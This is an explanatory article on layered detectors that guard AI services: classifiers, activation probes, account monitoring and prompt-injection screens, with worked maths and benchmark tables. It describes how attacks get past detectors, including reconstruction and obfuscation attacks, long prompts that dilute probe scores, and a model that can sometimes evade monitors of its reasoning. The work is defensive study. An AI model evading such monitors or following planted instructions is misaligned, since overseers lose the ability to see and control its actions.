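# Tripwire meshes: networks of detectors for adversarial inputs and misuse of AI systems

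## What a network of detectors is and how its performance is measured

A tripwire mesh is a network of detectors at several points in an AI service. The operator uses their signals together to decide how to respond. A detector is any component that scores an input, an output, an action or an account for signs of attack or misuse. When the score passes a threshold, the detector raises a flag, which may lead to a second check, a refusal, a human review or a ban. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use detectors to keep people from getting help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They also use them to keep outsiders from hijacking AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line.

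"Tripwire mesh" is a descriptive name, not a settled term. Engineers more often speak of layered safeguards or defence in depth, and "tripwire" already has other uses. *Tripwire* (2026), for example, is a method for triggering refusals in a single model through particular neurons. "Mesh" emphasises the connections between detectors, which may be absent in a set of layers. In a mesh, a flag at one point changes how the operator treats the same user at another.

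The word "tripwire" in the name comes from computer security. In 1992 Gene Kim and Eugene Spafford of Purdue University wrote Tripwire, a program that stored a checksum (a short number computed from a file's contents) for each important file on a machine and later recomputed it to see whether the file had changed. Network intrusion detection developed in the same years. Its programs searched traffic for known attack patterns or for departures from normal use, and by the early 1990s researchers were pooling reports from many machines to follow one intruder from account to account. The mathematics comes from earlier work on radar. Engineers had to decide whether a blip was an aircraft or noise, and they described each setting of the equipment by its chance of detecting a real target and its chance of a false alarm. From the 1980s others extended this to networks of sensors reporting to a common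 centre.

The analogy is imperfect because a conversation has no clean baseline like a file's checksum, and because attackers, unlike radar noise, can study the detectors.

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that research on attacks against machine learning came to judge every defence as if the attacker had direct, unlimited access to an isolated model. They found that all 31 defences against evasion in a widely used IBM toolbox either filtered the inputs or improved the model itself. They argue that a real attacker has to explore the system first, and that this exploration looks very different from ordinary use, so a defender who watches the whole system can often catch it early. The field had good reason to adopt the strict standard, since many published defences failed once an attacker knew how they worked, and a mesh should be tested just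 as hard. The argument also applies only when someone runs the model as a service, because nobody monitors how an attacker uses a downloaded copy.

### Where the detectors sit

Suppose an employee asks an AI agent to read a supplier's web page and enter the new prices in the company's order system. The first detector can check the prompt. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes running several classifiers at once, each a version of the company's Claude model that monitors for one type of violation during the conversation. Simpler tools also work here, such as the blocklists and hash-matching that OpenAI lists. Hash-matching compares a file's fingerprint with those of known prohibited material.

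An activation probe is a small classifier that directly reads a model's activations, the long lists of numbers into which the model turns a prompt. OpenAI added detectors that work on activations with its GPT-5.6 model, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). For the successor, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also added classifiers that monitor the model's written reasoning and actions and can stop its work automatically. Monitoring written reasoning is not fully reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than its predecessor did, and that it can sometimes evade the monitors when testers tell it to.

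Next the agent opens the supplier's page. Anyone who can edit that page can put instructions for AI agents in it, so fetched material needs a separate check. Google lists a classifier for such content among its Gemini assistant's defences. *Input threats*, a guide from the security non-profit OWASP, also recommends logging an identifier and a fingerprint for every retrieved passage that reaches the model, so that an investigator can trace a strange action back to one document and whoever wrote it.

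The agent enters the prices through a tool call, which turns its output into an action. For agents that do sensitive security work, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a page for developers, recommends comparing each proposed call with the approved scope before it runs, holding doubtful calls for a person to review, and denying all calls if the reviewer is unavailable. The reply to the employee is checked last. An exchange classifier judges it together with the prompt that produced it, which helps when neither looks alarming alone.

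All of these detectors can work on a single request, but the rest need a record of earlier requests. To monitor an account, Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for behaviour that breaks the rules only in aggregate, such as an automated influence campaign. Monitoring a group of accounts is harder because the operator first needs linkage, a way to tell that several accounts belong to one actor.

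Detecting misuse across interactions requires retaining data, which can conflict with customers' privacy requirements. Many business customers want zero data retention, meaning that the AI company discards prompts and replies once it has processed them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that checking each interaction and then discarding the data is not enough, because the most sophisticated misuse is spread over many sessions and accounts. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes the same argument. Both companies were announcing products, but the argument does not depend on trusting them, because a detector that retains nothing cannot combine evidence from separate interactions. Anthropic's approach is to keep the records in cloud storage that the customer controls and send flags to the customer's staff. OpenAI's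 automated systems would send OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert.

The outermost detection point is at other companies. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models in July 2026 with 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of five dangerous fields. They found 63 universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. They found none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, even after experts assembled another 500 jailbreaks. An attacker whom one company blocks can therefore try another. Timm, Struppek and colleagues recommend screening inputs, reasoning and outputs, but their ranking measures refusal training and detectors together, so it doesn't show how much the detectors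 contributed. They also didn't test attacks that adapt to the target's answers. Companies share some of what they learn. Anthropic (2026), for example, publishes accounts of misuse partly so that other developers can recognise similar patterns.

### Adversarial inputs and misuse

The network detects adversarial inputs and misuse, which overlap. An adversarial input is material designed to make a model behave in ways its operator forbids. One type is the jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets a model to give help it is meant to refuse. The other is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the AI reads in order to redirect it, as with the planted text on the supplier's page. OpenAI calls this indirect prompt injection, and calls it direct when a user tries to override the developer's instructions. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating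 indirect prompt injections*, notes that the indirect kind may not require any user input.

Misuse depends on the user's purpose. Someone who wants to do harm may never need to trick the system, because each request can look harmless. In July 2026 Anthropic published the scheme behind its cybersecurity classifiers, which sorts requests into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. High-risk dual use includes penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to break into its systems and report the holes. An attacker and a tester may type the same words. The differences are who they are and what the system's owner has authorised, and a classifier can't determine either from the text. In biology, too, legitimate requests can resemble harmful ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug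 that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

Plenty of attacks are both at once, with a jailbreak opening the way to a harmful project. But a hobbyist may jailbreak a model out of curiosity, and a patient criminal may do without jailbreaks entirely. The distinction matters most when an operator decides whom to act against. In a prompt injection the account holder is usually the victim, and banning the account would punish the wrong person. The same goes for stolen credentials, which Anthropic says figure in some of the misuse it has seen on business accounts. (Much of this machinery also watches for a model that oversteps its authority with no attacker involved, as OpenAI's monitors on Astra do.)

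### Four numbers

Four quantities measure a detector's performance, and all four can be defined from a table of counts. In an invented example, an operator runs a detector over 100,000 exchanges, of which 100 are attacks.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless exchanges | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

- The **detection rate**, also called recall, is the share of attacks that the detector flags: 90 / 100 = 90%.
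- The **false alarm rate** is the share of harmless items that it flags: 999 / 99,900 = 1%.
- **Precision** is the share of flags that are real attacks: 90 / 1,089, or about 8%.
- The **base rate** is the share of all traffic that is an attack: 100 / 100,000 = 0.1%.

Eleven in twelve flags are false alarms because attacks are so rare, even though the first two figures look good. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the ten missed attacks but also flag more harmless exchanges, and raising it would do the reverse.

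A false alarm rate means little without its unit, such as exchanges or accounts. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless exchanges and its errors are independent, about 87% of accounts that send 200 harmless messages in a month will get at least one flag (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰).

Companies rarely publish all four numbers, and the figures they do publish often measure something else. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That rate counts correct and false flags together, like the 1,089 in 100,000 above. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures measure the models' own behaviour, not the performance of the detectors around them. OpenAI's system card also includes a measure stricter than an average, in which the attacker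 gets *n* attempts and the model passes only if it withholds unsafe help in all of them.

An operator also can't count the top row of the table directly, because in live traffic the ten missed attacks look like everything else. Estimates of the detection rate therefore come largely from red-teaming, meaning authorised attempts to defeat the defence, and cover only the attacks the testers thought of. OpenAI tried to reduce this problem in its jailbreak tests by drawing half the prompts from an attacking model that it had kept out of training.

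The false alarm rate also depends on what counts as harmless. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably fine, in a zone it calls the safety margin, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It counts these benign requests as false positives. But Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block penetration testing, so under the company's definition of scope, blocking an honest tester is a correct decision, although the tester has done nothing wrong. Two people could therefore report quite different false alarm rates from the same log. A stated rate is of little use unless its author says who labelled the items and by what rule.

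### What follows a flag

The harm a false alarm does depends on the response it triggers. OWASP advises choosing the response based on confidence, the type of threat and its likely impact, and says a log entry may be enough when confidence is low. An item with a suspicious score can also go to a slower, more thorough detector, and an honest user then notices at most a short delay.

Some responses to a detection change the answer without ending the conversation. Anthropic can add to the model's standing instructions when a classifier suspects that a user wants spam or malware. With Fable 5, it passed flagged requests to a less capable model and told the user each time. This fallback made it easier to launch with very broad classifiers that covered almost all of biology. In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed them, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. It says the new version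 still generally flags harmful and dual-use research, but it doesn't give a percentage.

Operators need a way to stop an agent in the middle of a task. When OpenAI's monitor pauses a task, ChatGPT may ask the user to review the action before it continues, while a task running through the API ends. OpenAI acknowledges that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious link to security. OWASP says containment must not depend on the agent's cooperation, so the operator should be able to revoke the agent's credentials or isolate its session.

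More severe responses apply to the account. OpenAI has Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it rates as higher risk, and its monitors use more context for those users. The mesh thus uses an account's history to adjust the threshold for its next prompt. On its API, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access to its strongest cyber models. If the customer has given each end user a separate identifier, OpenAI can cut off one person after warnings and human review. Without identifiers, the whole organisation may lose access. Customers can appeal. For individual ChatGPT users, OpenAI usually warns the user or blocks the reply, and bans accounts only for egregious behaviour.

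A few flags start an investigation. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, investigators work out what the actor did and, where the evidence allows, who it was. They then ban the accounts, feed the findings back into the classifiers, and sometimes tell governments or other companies. OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

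## Classifiers and activation probes that read a conversation

Most detectors that judge the text of a conversation are language models. A developer fine-tunes a small model by continuing its training on labelled examples until it gives each text a score for harm. These examples are hard to get because real attacks are rare and a new kind of misuse has no recorded cases.

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on examples generated from a written policy. The policy lists kinds of requests that the detector should block and similar kinds that it should allow. For example, it might list growing a dangerous pathogen as blocked and explaining how vaccines work as allowed. A language model then writes prompts and replies for each entry in many styles and languages, and disguises some of them with known jailbreak techniques. Each example gets its label from the entry it was written for,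 so nobody has to label thousands of conversations by hand. To update the policy, the developer edits the list and generates a new set of examples.

A weakness of this method is that the classifier learns from attacks written by a language model, and real users may write differently. A developer can also skip the training, give a general-purpose model the policy and the conversation, and ask whether the conversation violates the policy. This prompted classifier is easy to change, but it usually needs a larger model and so costs more to run.

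### Reading the prompt and the reply together

The first version of Anthropic's system had one classifier for the prompt and another for the reply. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe two kinds of attack that evaded both. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters the parts of a harmful request through harmless-looking material and has the model put them together, so a classifier that has only the prompt gets fragments. In an output obfuscation attack, the model answers in metaphors or substitute names, and sometimes only the prompt explains what they stand for. Without the prompt, the reply looks like a recipe or a riddle.

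An exchange classifier closes this gap by reading both the prompt and the reply. It first scores the prompt alone, then scores the reply as the model writes it, in batches of tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process). Reconstruction attacks often become visible at this stage, because the model has to reassemble the pieces somewhere, and the result tends to resemble the ciphers that prompt classifiers already learn to block. Cunningham and colleagues ran their prompt classifier on whole exchanges and didn't need a new training method.

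Paid testers found about half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt in the exchange classifier as in the older pair. The comparison is rough because they found only two vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier, and the systems guarded different Claude models.

Disguising an attack can also make the model's answers less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 answer difficult science questions under two such attacks, its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one and 32% under the other. A detector that forces attackers to use heavier disguise therefore does some good even when the disguise works. But the gap between the two results suggests that a determined attacker could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

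The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the pair, because a larger model had to read every reply. One way to save money is to reuse work that the protected model has already done. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) append a short instruction just after Claude replies, asking it to assess the conversation. Claude labels whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should look at it and whether Claude refused. The conversation is still in the model's cache, so the model only has to process the instruction and generate a few words. On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with false alarms on 1% of conversations.

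Those percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't account for attacks that both missed. A jailbreak that has misled the model is also still in its context during self-assessment and could mislead it again, which is a reason not to rely on self-assessment alone. Anthropic uses it as one layer among several, and Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 it has revealed large-scale misuse that the other methods hadn't identified. Its main limit is that it happens after the user has the reply.

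### The linear probe, step by step

An activation probe also reuses the model's computation, but it can do so while the model is still writing. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces several thousand activations. These carry information about the token and everything before it, because the model uses that information to choose the next word. It is usually easy to determine from the activations whether the conversation is about nerve agents or gardening.

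The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. This gives a raw score, or logit, for token *t*:

zₜ = w · aₜ + b

Here aₜ is the list of activations at that token, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. Training sets w and b and leaves the model itself alone. The sigmoid function then turns the logit into a number between 0 and 1, which the operator can read as a probability of harm:

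pₜ = σ(zₜ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ))

Suppose a model had only three activations per token, with values 0.5, −1 and 2, and training had set the probe's weights to 1.2, 0.4 and 0.9 and its constant to −3. The weighted sum is 0.6 − 0.4 + 1.8 = 2. Adding the constant gives a logit of −1, and the sigmoid of −1 is about 0.27. A real probe does the same calculation with far more numbers. The probe that Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4 concatenates the activations from every layer, and it did worse when they gave it fewer layers.

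A score for every token creates a problem with noise. A reply may run to thousands of tokens, and one freak score among them could stop it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the logits over the latest 16 tokens during training:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If fifteen tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 8, that one token alone would get a probability above 99.9%, but the average logit is −3.25, which corresponds to about 4%. Harmful text should give high scores over a run of tokens, which keeps the average high. In live use, the system replaces this average with an exponential moving average, which mixes each new logit into a running value, so it has to store only one number per conversation.

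The training labels raise a harder problem. Each label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token before the rest of the text is written. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless question about laboratory equipment, and only one goes on to ask for help with a weapon. Ordinary training applies the exchange's label to every token, so the opening is labeled harmful in one exchange and harmless in the other. If both kinds of exchange are equally common, the score that best fits these labels is 0.5, and the probe would learn to give that score to harmless questions about laboratory equipment.

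Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by changing how much each token counts in the loss, the measure of error that training reduces:

L = Σₜ αₜ · ℓ(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), where αₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. ℓ is binary cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a wrong probability, which grows steeply when the probe gives the wrong label a high probability. The weights αₜ come from a softmax, a formula that gives most of the total weight to the highest scores, and τ controls how strongly it favors them. They used τ = 1.

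Suppose the smoothed logits in a harmful exchange are −4 on the opening and 3 on the dangerous part. Each token in the dangerous part then has about 1,100 times the weight of a token in the opening (e⁷ ≈ 1,097), so scoring the opening as harmless adds almost nothing to the probe's penalty. Scoring the whole exchange as harmless would still be penalized, because the weights always add up to one. The penalty would fall on the highest-scoring tokens and push their scores up.

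In a harmless exchange, the same rule puts nearly all the weight on a single stretch that the detector confidently mistakes for harmful, and penalizes the mistake heavily. This suits a system in which one flag blocks the rest of the reply.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak exchanges from testers whose work was not used in training. They set every detector's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chats. The probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks. It did almost as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a complete language model, and better than a classifier about a third of that size. The probe did clearly worse without the smoothing and the weighted loss, and either one alone gave only part of the gain. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did, which the ordinary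 chats used to set the threshold wouldn't reveal. Anthropic combined the probe and the classifier in one system because they make partly different mistakes.

### What a probe costs

The argument for probes is that they need far less compute. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the compute for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A linear probe over all the layers has 46 × 4,096 = 188,416 weights, and each weight needs one multiplication and one addition per token, for a total of 376,832 operations per token.

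To process the same token, a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, also needs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 8 billion operations. That is about 21,000 times as many as the probe needs. This estimate leaves out the work the classifier does to relate each token to earlier ones, so the true ratio is, if anything, higher.

The probe needs little extra compute because it reuses the representation of the text that the protected model already computes when it replies. In an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a linear probe performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the protected model. Retraining just the model's last layer as a detector worked better and beat separate classifiers a quarter of the model's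 size.

### Google's probes and the problem of long inputs

Google's experience shows that a probe can do well in one test and fail in another. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers studied only the prompts and left the replies for later work. A cybersecurity probe has to distinguish attacks from both defensive work and ordinary programming.

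Their probes make one decision for a whole prompt, so they need a rule for combining the tokens' scores. The plainest rule takes the average. An attention probe uses a weighted average, in which training determines which tokens deserve more weight:

f = Σⱼ exp(q · yⱼ)(v · yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q · yⱼ)

yⱼ is a processed version of token *j*'s activations. The learned list q determines how much the token matters, and the learned list v determines how harmful it looks. A probe may have several pairs of q and v, called heads, and add up their results.

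Kramár and colleagues trained probes mostly on short prompts and tested them on very long ones. Gemini accepts about a million tokens at once, enough for several large codebases. The attention probe missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones. The averaging linear probe missed 99% of the long ones.

The cause is dilution. Imagine a 50-token attack in a prompt with 900,000 tokens of harmless code. Even if the probe gives each of those 50 tokens a hundred times the weight of an ordinary one, the attack makes up only about half a percent of the average. (In one place the study describes the attention probe's fault as overtriggering, meaning too many false alarms, but the results show the opposite. It flagged none of the long harmless prompts.)

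The first remedy, the MultiMax probe, uses each head's highest-scoring token instead of an average, so harmless text can't dilute the signal from an attack. It missed only 0.4% of long attacks but flagged nearly 8% of long harmless prompts, because any one of a million tokens can trigger a false alarm. A variant with 20 heads flagged 82% of those harmless prompts.

A compromise worked better. The probe slides a window of ten tokens along the prompt, takes the weighted average inside each window and keeps the highest result. Because a short attack can fill a window, it can usually raise that result more than a single odd token can. Kramár and colleagues chose this design for their later experiments. They also ran AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and found one similar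 to MultiMax on its own.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention probe with sliding window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Best AlphaEvolve design | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
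| Gemini 2.5 Flash as prompted classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as prompted classifier | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |

Training on long prompts also fixed the problem, and gave slightly better figures than the sliding window. It cost 22 times as much, because the activations for prompts of a million tokens don't fit in the training hardware's memory and engineers have to keep moving them in and out. A better rule for combining scores gave almost the same result without the extra cost. The last row of the table shows that the smallest Gemini model missed more than half of the long attacks, so the weakness isn't limited to probes.

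Kramár and colleagues built the long prompts by surrounding a short request with public code, and placed the attacks at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code. Real long sessions are less tidy, so the results may not carry over to them. The error margins are also wide enough that the top few designs are effectively tied.

The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier, missed half as many of each. A probe that passes its uncertain cases to a language model does better than the probe alone, at a small fraction of the cost of sending every case. Google has since put probes into public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't do much against attackers who adapt.

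### A probe with memory

The sliding window finds the worst ten tokens in a prompt but keeps no record of what led up to them, beyond what the model's activations carry. This matters for agents, whose sessions can contain hours of ordinary work and one harmful step. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI (2026) built a probe with a memory to monitor Beam, a large language model from the company.

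At each token the probe takes 5,120 activations from one layer and compresses them to 64 features. It then updates a memory of 128 numbers, using a simple kind of recurrent network called a minGRU:

sₜ = (1 − gₜ) · sₜ₋₁ + gₜ · cₜ

The old memory is sₜ₋₁, the new content is cₜ, and gₜ is a set of values between 0 and 1 that determine how much of each number in the memory to overwrite. The network computes both gₜ and cₜ from the current token's features. A weighted sum and a sigmoid then turn the memory into a score, as in a linear probe. The memory never grows, so the ten-thousandth token takes no more computation than the first. The whole probe has about 350,000 trainable numbers and needs roughly 690,000 operations per token, less than twice as many as the linear probe above.

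Alfano and colleagues also label their data differently. Anthropic labels exchanges, and Kramár and colleagues label whole prompts. Alfano and colleagues cut each trace, the full record of an agent's session with its tool calls, into chunks that each hold one request, action or explanation. A language model chooses the boundaries and then works through a fixed series of questions about Reflection's own cyber policy for each chunk. If an answer is uncertain, the model follows both branches, and the chunk gets a label only if every branch leads to the same verdict. Because each chunk is labelled separately, a refusal in the middle of an attack counts as harmless. This process produced about a million labelled chunks for training.

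In the main test, Alfano and colleagues set the thresholds so that each detector flagged at most 5% of harmless traces in a separate validation set. The probe then found 93.1% of the harmful chunks. The text monitor, a general-purpose model (Kimi K3) prompted with a description of the policy, found 72.7%.

Reflection chose almost everything in this comparison. It wrote the policy, and its judge labelled the test data by the same procedure as the training data, so the 93.1% measures how well the probe reproduces the judge's verdicts on new traces. The probe had learned from a million of the judge's earlier verdicts, while Kimi K3 had a written prompt and one attempt per chunk. The judge could take many steps to decide each label. About half of the 6,282 test traces came from deployment records, and the rest came from Reflection's own automated red-teaming and two outside suppliers, Gray Swan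 and Handshake.

The probe was also stricter at the level of chunks, flagging 10.8% of harmless chunks where Kimi K3 flagged 7.2%. It still had a clear lead when Alfano and colleagues compared both detectors over the same range of false alarm rates, so the difference in strictness doesn't explain away the gap. Most of the probe's false alarms came from traces that contained harm elsewhere. It flagged 21% of the harmless chunks in those traces, against 0.8% in wholly harmless traces. The team read some of the flagged chunks and many seemed to contain harm that the judge had overlooked, so some of the false alarms may not be errors.

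The probe is only slightly better than Kimi K3 at detecting whether a trace contains harm anywhere, scoring 94.1% against 92.6%. Its larger advantage is in locating the harm, and chunk labels account for much of that. When the team trained the same network with a single label per trace, it became slightly better at identifying harmful traces but far worse at locating the harm within them. An operator who only wants to know which sessions to review could use the cheaper trace labels, but stopping an agent before a particular command and letting it carry on afterwards requires chunk labels.

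In one test session, a user presented the destruction of a billing system's records as routine decommissioning. The probe did not flag the first step, a check of what was on the machines, but it flagged both the request to overwrite the data and the agent's attempt to do so. Kimi K3 scored these two chunks at 55 and 50 out of 100, below its thresholds of 63 and 73. Alfano and colleagues chose this example, so it doesn't show how often such cases occur. Across all 2,828 harmful traces, the first flag fell within the first harmful chunk in 1,586, before it in 279 and after it in 795. The other 168 traces got no flag.

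Results on other people's data were more mixed. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56% and Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%, though Kimi K3 judged each session as a whole and so had fewer chances to raise a false alarm. On short, isolated requests, the probe caught slightly more harmful ones (79% against 75%) but flagged about twice as many harmless ones (5.7% against 2.9%). The text monitors performed better at low false alarm rates.

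Gray Swan had also recorded 15,507 attacks on Beam, 1,282 of them successful. The probe flagged all but 87 of the successful attacks, and it flagged 1,171 before the answer began. Because these attacks were recordings, the attacker had no chance to notice the probe and try something else.

The Reflection study also addresses the doubt about synthetic training data. A probe trained only on the company's synthetic traces worked well on new synthetic traces but much less well on the deployment and supplier data. It scored 0.70 on that data, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a probe trained on a mixed set of similar size scored 0.84. The mixed set barely reduced performance on the synthetic traces. Synthetic examples can therefore be used to start training a detector, but it also needs some real traffic.

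Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, offer a stopgap for harms so new that nobody has labeled examples. They pick individual neurons in a model by looking at which passages activate them, then use those neurons as detectors with no training. These detectors generally do better than a keyword search but usually worse than a trained classifier.

### Running a probe in a live service

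Most of the practical difficulty of running a probe comes from how models are served, rather than from the number of operations. Companies serve language models with engines such as vLLM and SGLang, open-source programs that handle many users' requests at once. At each step, the engine combines tokens from different requests into one table of activations. One request may contribute a single new token and another several hundred from a long prompt, and the mixture changes at the next step. If the system matched a row to the wrong request, it could flag one user for someone else's conversation.

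*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library from the startup Wrynx for running activation probes in vLLM. Users supply their own trained probes. The library recomputes at every step which row of activations belongs to which request, and stops with an error if it can't tell. It also guards against a fault that is harder to notice. For one common family of models, vLLM passes a layer's output along in two parts and adds them together later. A probe that read only the first part would still produce scores, but from the wrong numbers.

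The operator then has to choose whether to run the probe inline or asynchronously. An inline probe runs as part of generating the reply, so it can stop a request, but it makes the user wait. An asynchronous probe receives copies of the activations through a queue and adds no delay, but it can only report what it finds. If it falls behind, the library by default discards the oldest entries in the queue.

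Inline probes need a rule for what happens when they are too slow or crash. They can fail open, which lets the reply continue unchecked, or fail closed, which ends it. Khatri recommends failing closed where unchecked output would be worse than a truncated answer. Under that rule, a faulty probe causes an outage for honest users. In vLLM, even a short wait for a probe delays every request in the same batch.

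Stopping generation isn't instant either. vLLM schedules a whole step before it checks for cancelled requests, so the model produces at least one more token after the alarm and may produce a few under heavy load. Alfano and colleagues hold back each token until its score arrives, so the user never receives these unchecked tokens.

They also measured how much the probe slows the service, with Beam running on four of Nvidia's B300 chips for 64 simultaneous users. With the probe on a fifth chip of its own, total output fell by 0.6%, the figure Reflection puts forward, but output per chip fell by about a fifth. With the probe on one of the existing four, total output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Few users would notice either change. Losing 5% of capacity is still a real expense for a company that serves millions of people, though a second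 model reading everything would cost far more.

Before letting a detector block anyone, an operator can run it in shadow, where it scores live traffic but its flags have no effect. Cunningham and colleagues did this for a month from December 2025 with the combined probe and classifier on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It would have refused 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for the first version of Constitutional Classifiers. An operator can learn from a shadow run whether a detector that behaved well on test data would block large numbers of customers, but not how many of those refusals would be mistakes.

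A probe also needs more upkeep than a text classifier. Its weights are specific to one model's activations, so a developer has to retrain it for each new model. A change of policy also requires new labels and retraining. Running a probe requires access to the activations, so a business that uses a closed model through an API can put its own text classifier in front of the model but depends on the provider for a probe.

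## Detectors and decoys inside agent systems

Much of what an agent reads comes from people other than its user, and any of it may contain a prompt injection. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) explains that the model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the fetched material as text and has no structural way to separate them.

An agent's actions can also be harmful in themselves. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on a software project. The same command deletes a branch the user has finished with or one a colleague still needs, so a detector that looks for dangerous text misses the harmful deletion. Operators therefore screen what the agent reads and separately check what it is about to do.

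### Screening what the agent reads

The easiest defence to add is a small classifier that scores every tool output, such as a web page or a search result, before the agent reads it. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system drops the output or stops the task. Developers can download many such classifiers and use them without changing the agent.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared fifteen detectors on three test sets. Two of the sets, AgentDojo and τ-bench, simulate agents that do office work, banking and customer service. The third, BIPIA, consists of emails, tables and code with instructions planted in them. To get agent outputs that were certain to be harmless, Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each task with no attack present. Liu then planted the attacks, replayed the same calls, and labelled every output that had changed as an injection.

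| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | Harmless AgentDojo tasks blocked | AgentDojo injections caught | τ-bench injections caught | BIPIA injections caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor-1.5B | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
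| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

The two false alarm columns use each detector's default threshold. For the three detection columns, Liu reset the threshold on each test set so that the detector flagged 1% of harmless items.

Some of these detectors would make an agent nearly useless. PIGuard gave its maximum score to the message "Password updated." ProtectAI v2 flagged 30% of harmless outputs but would have stopped 69% of harmless tasks, because most tasks need several outputs and a single flag stops the whole task. It flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages, so a test on prose wouldn't have revealed the problem. A detector's false alarm rate on one agent test set predicted its rank on the other, so an operator can find detectors with high false alarm rates by replaying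 harmless tasks.

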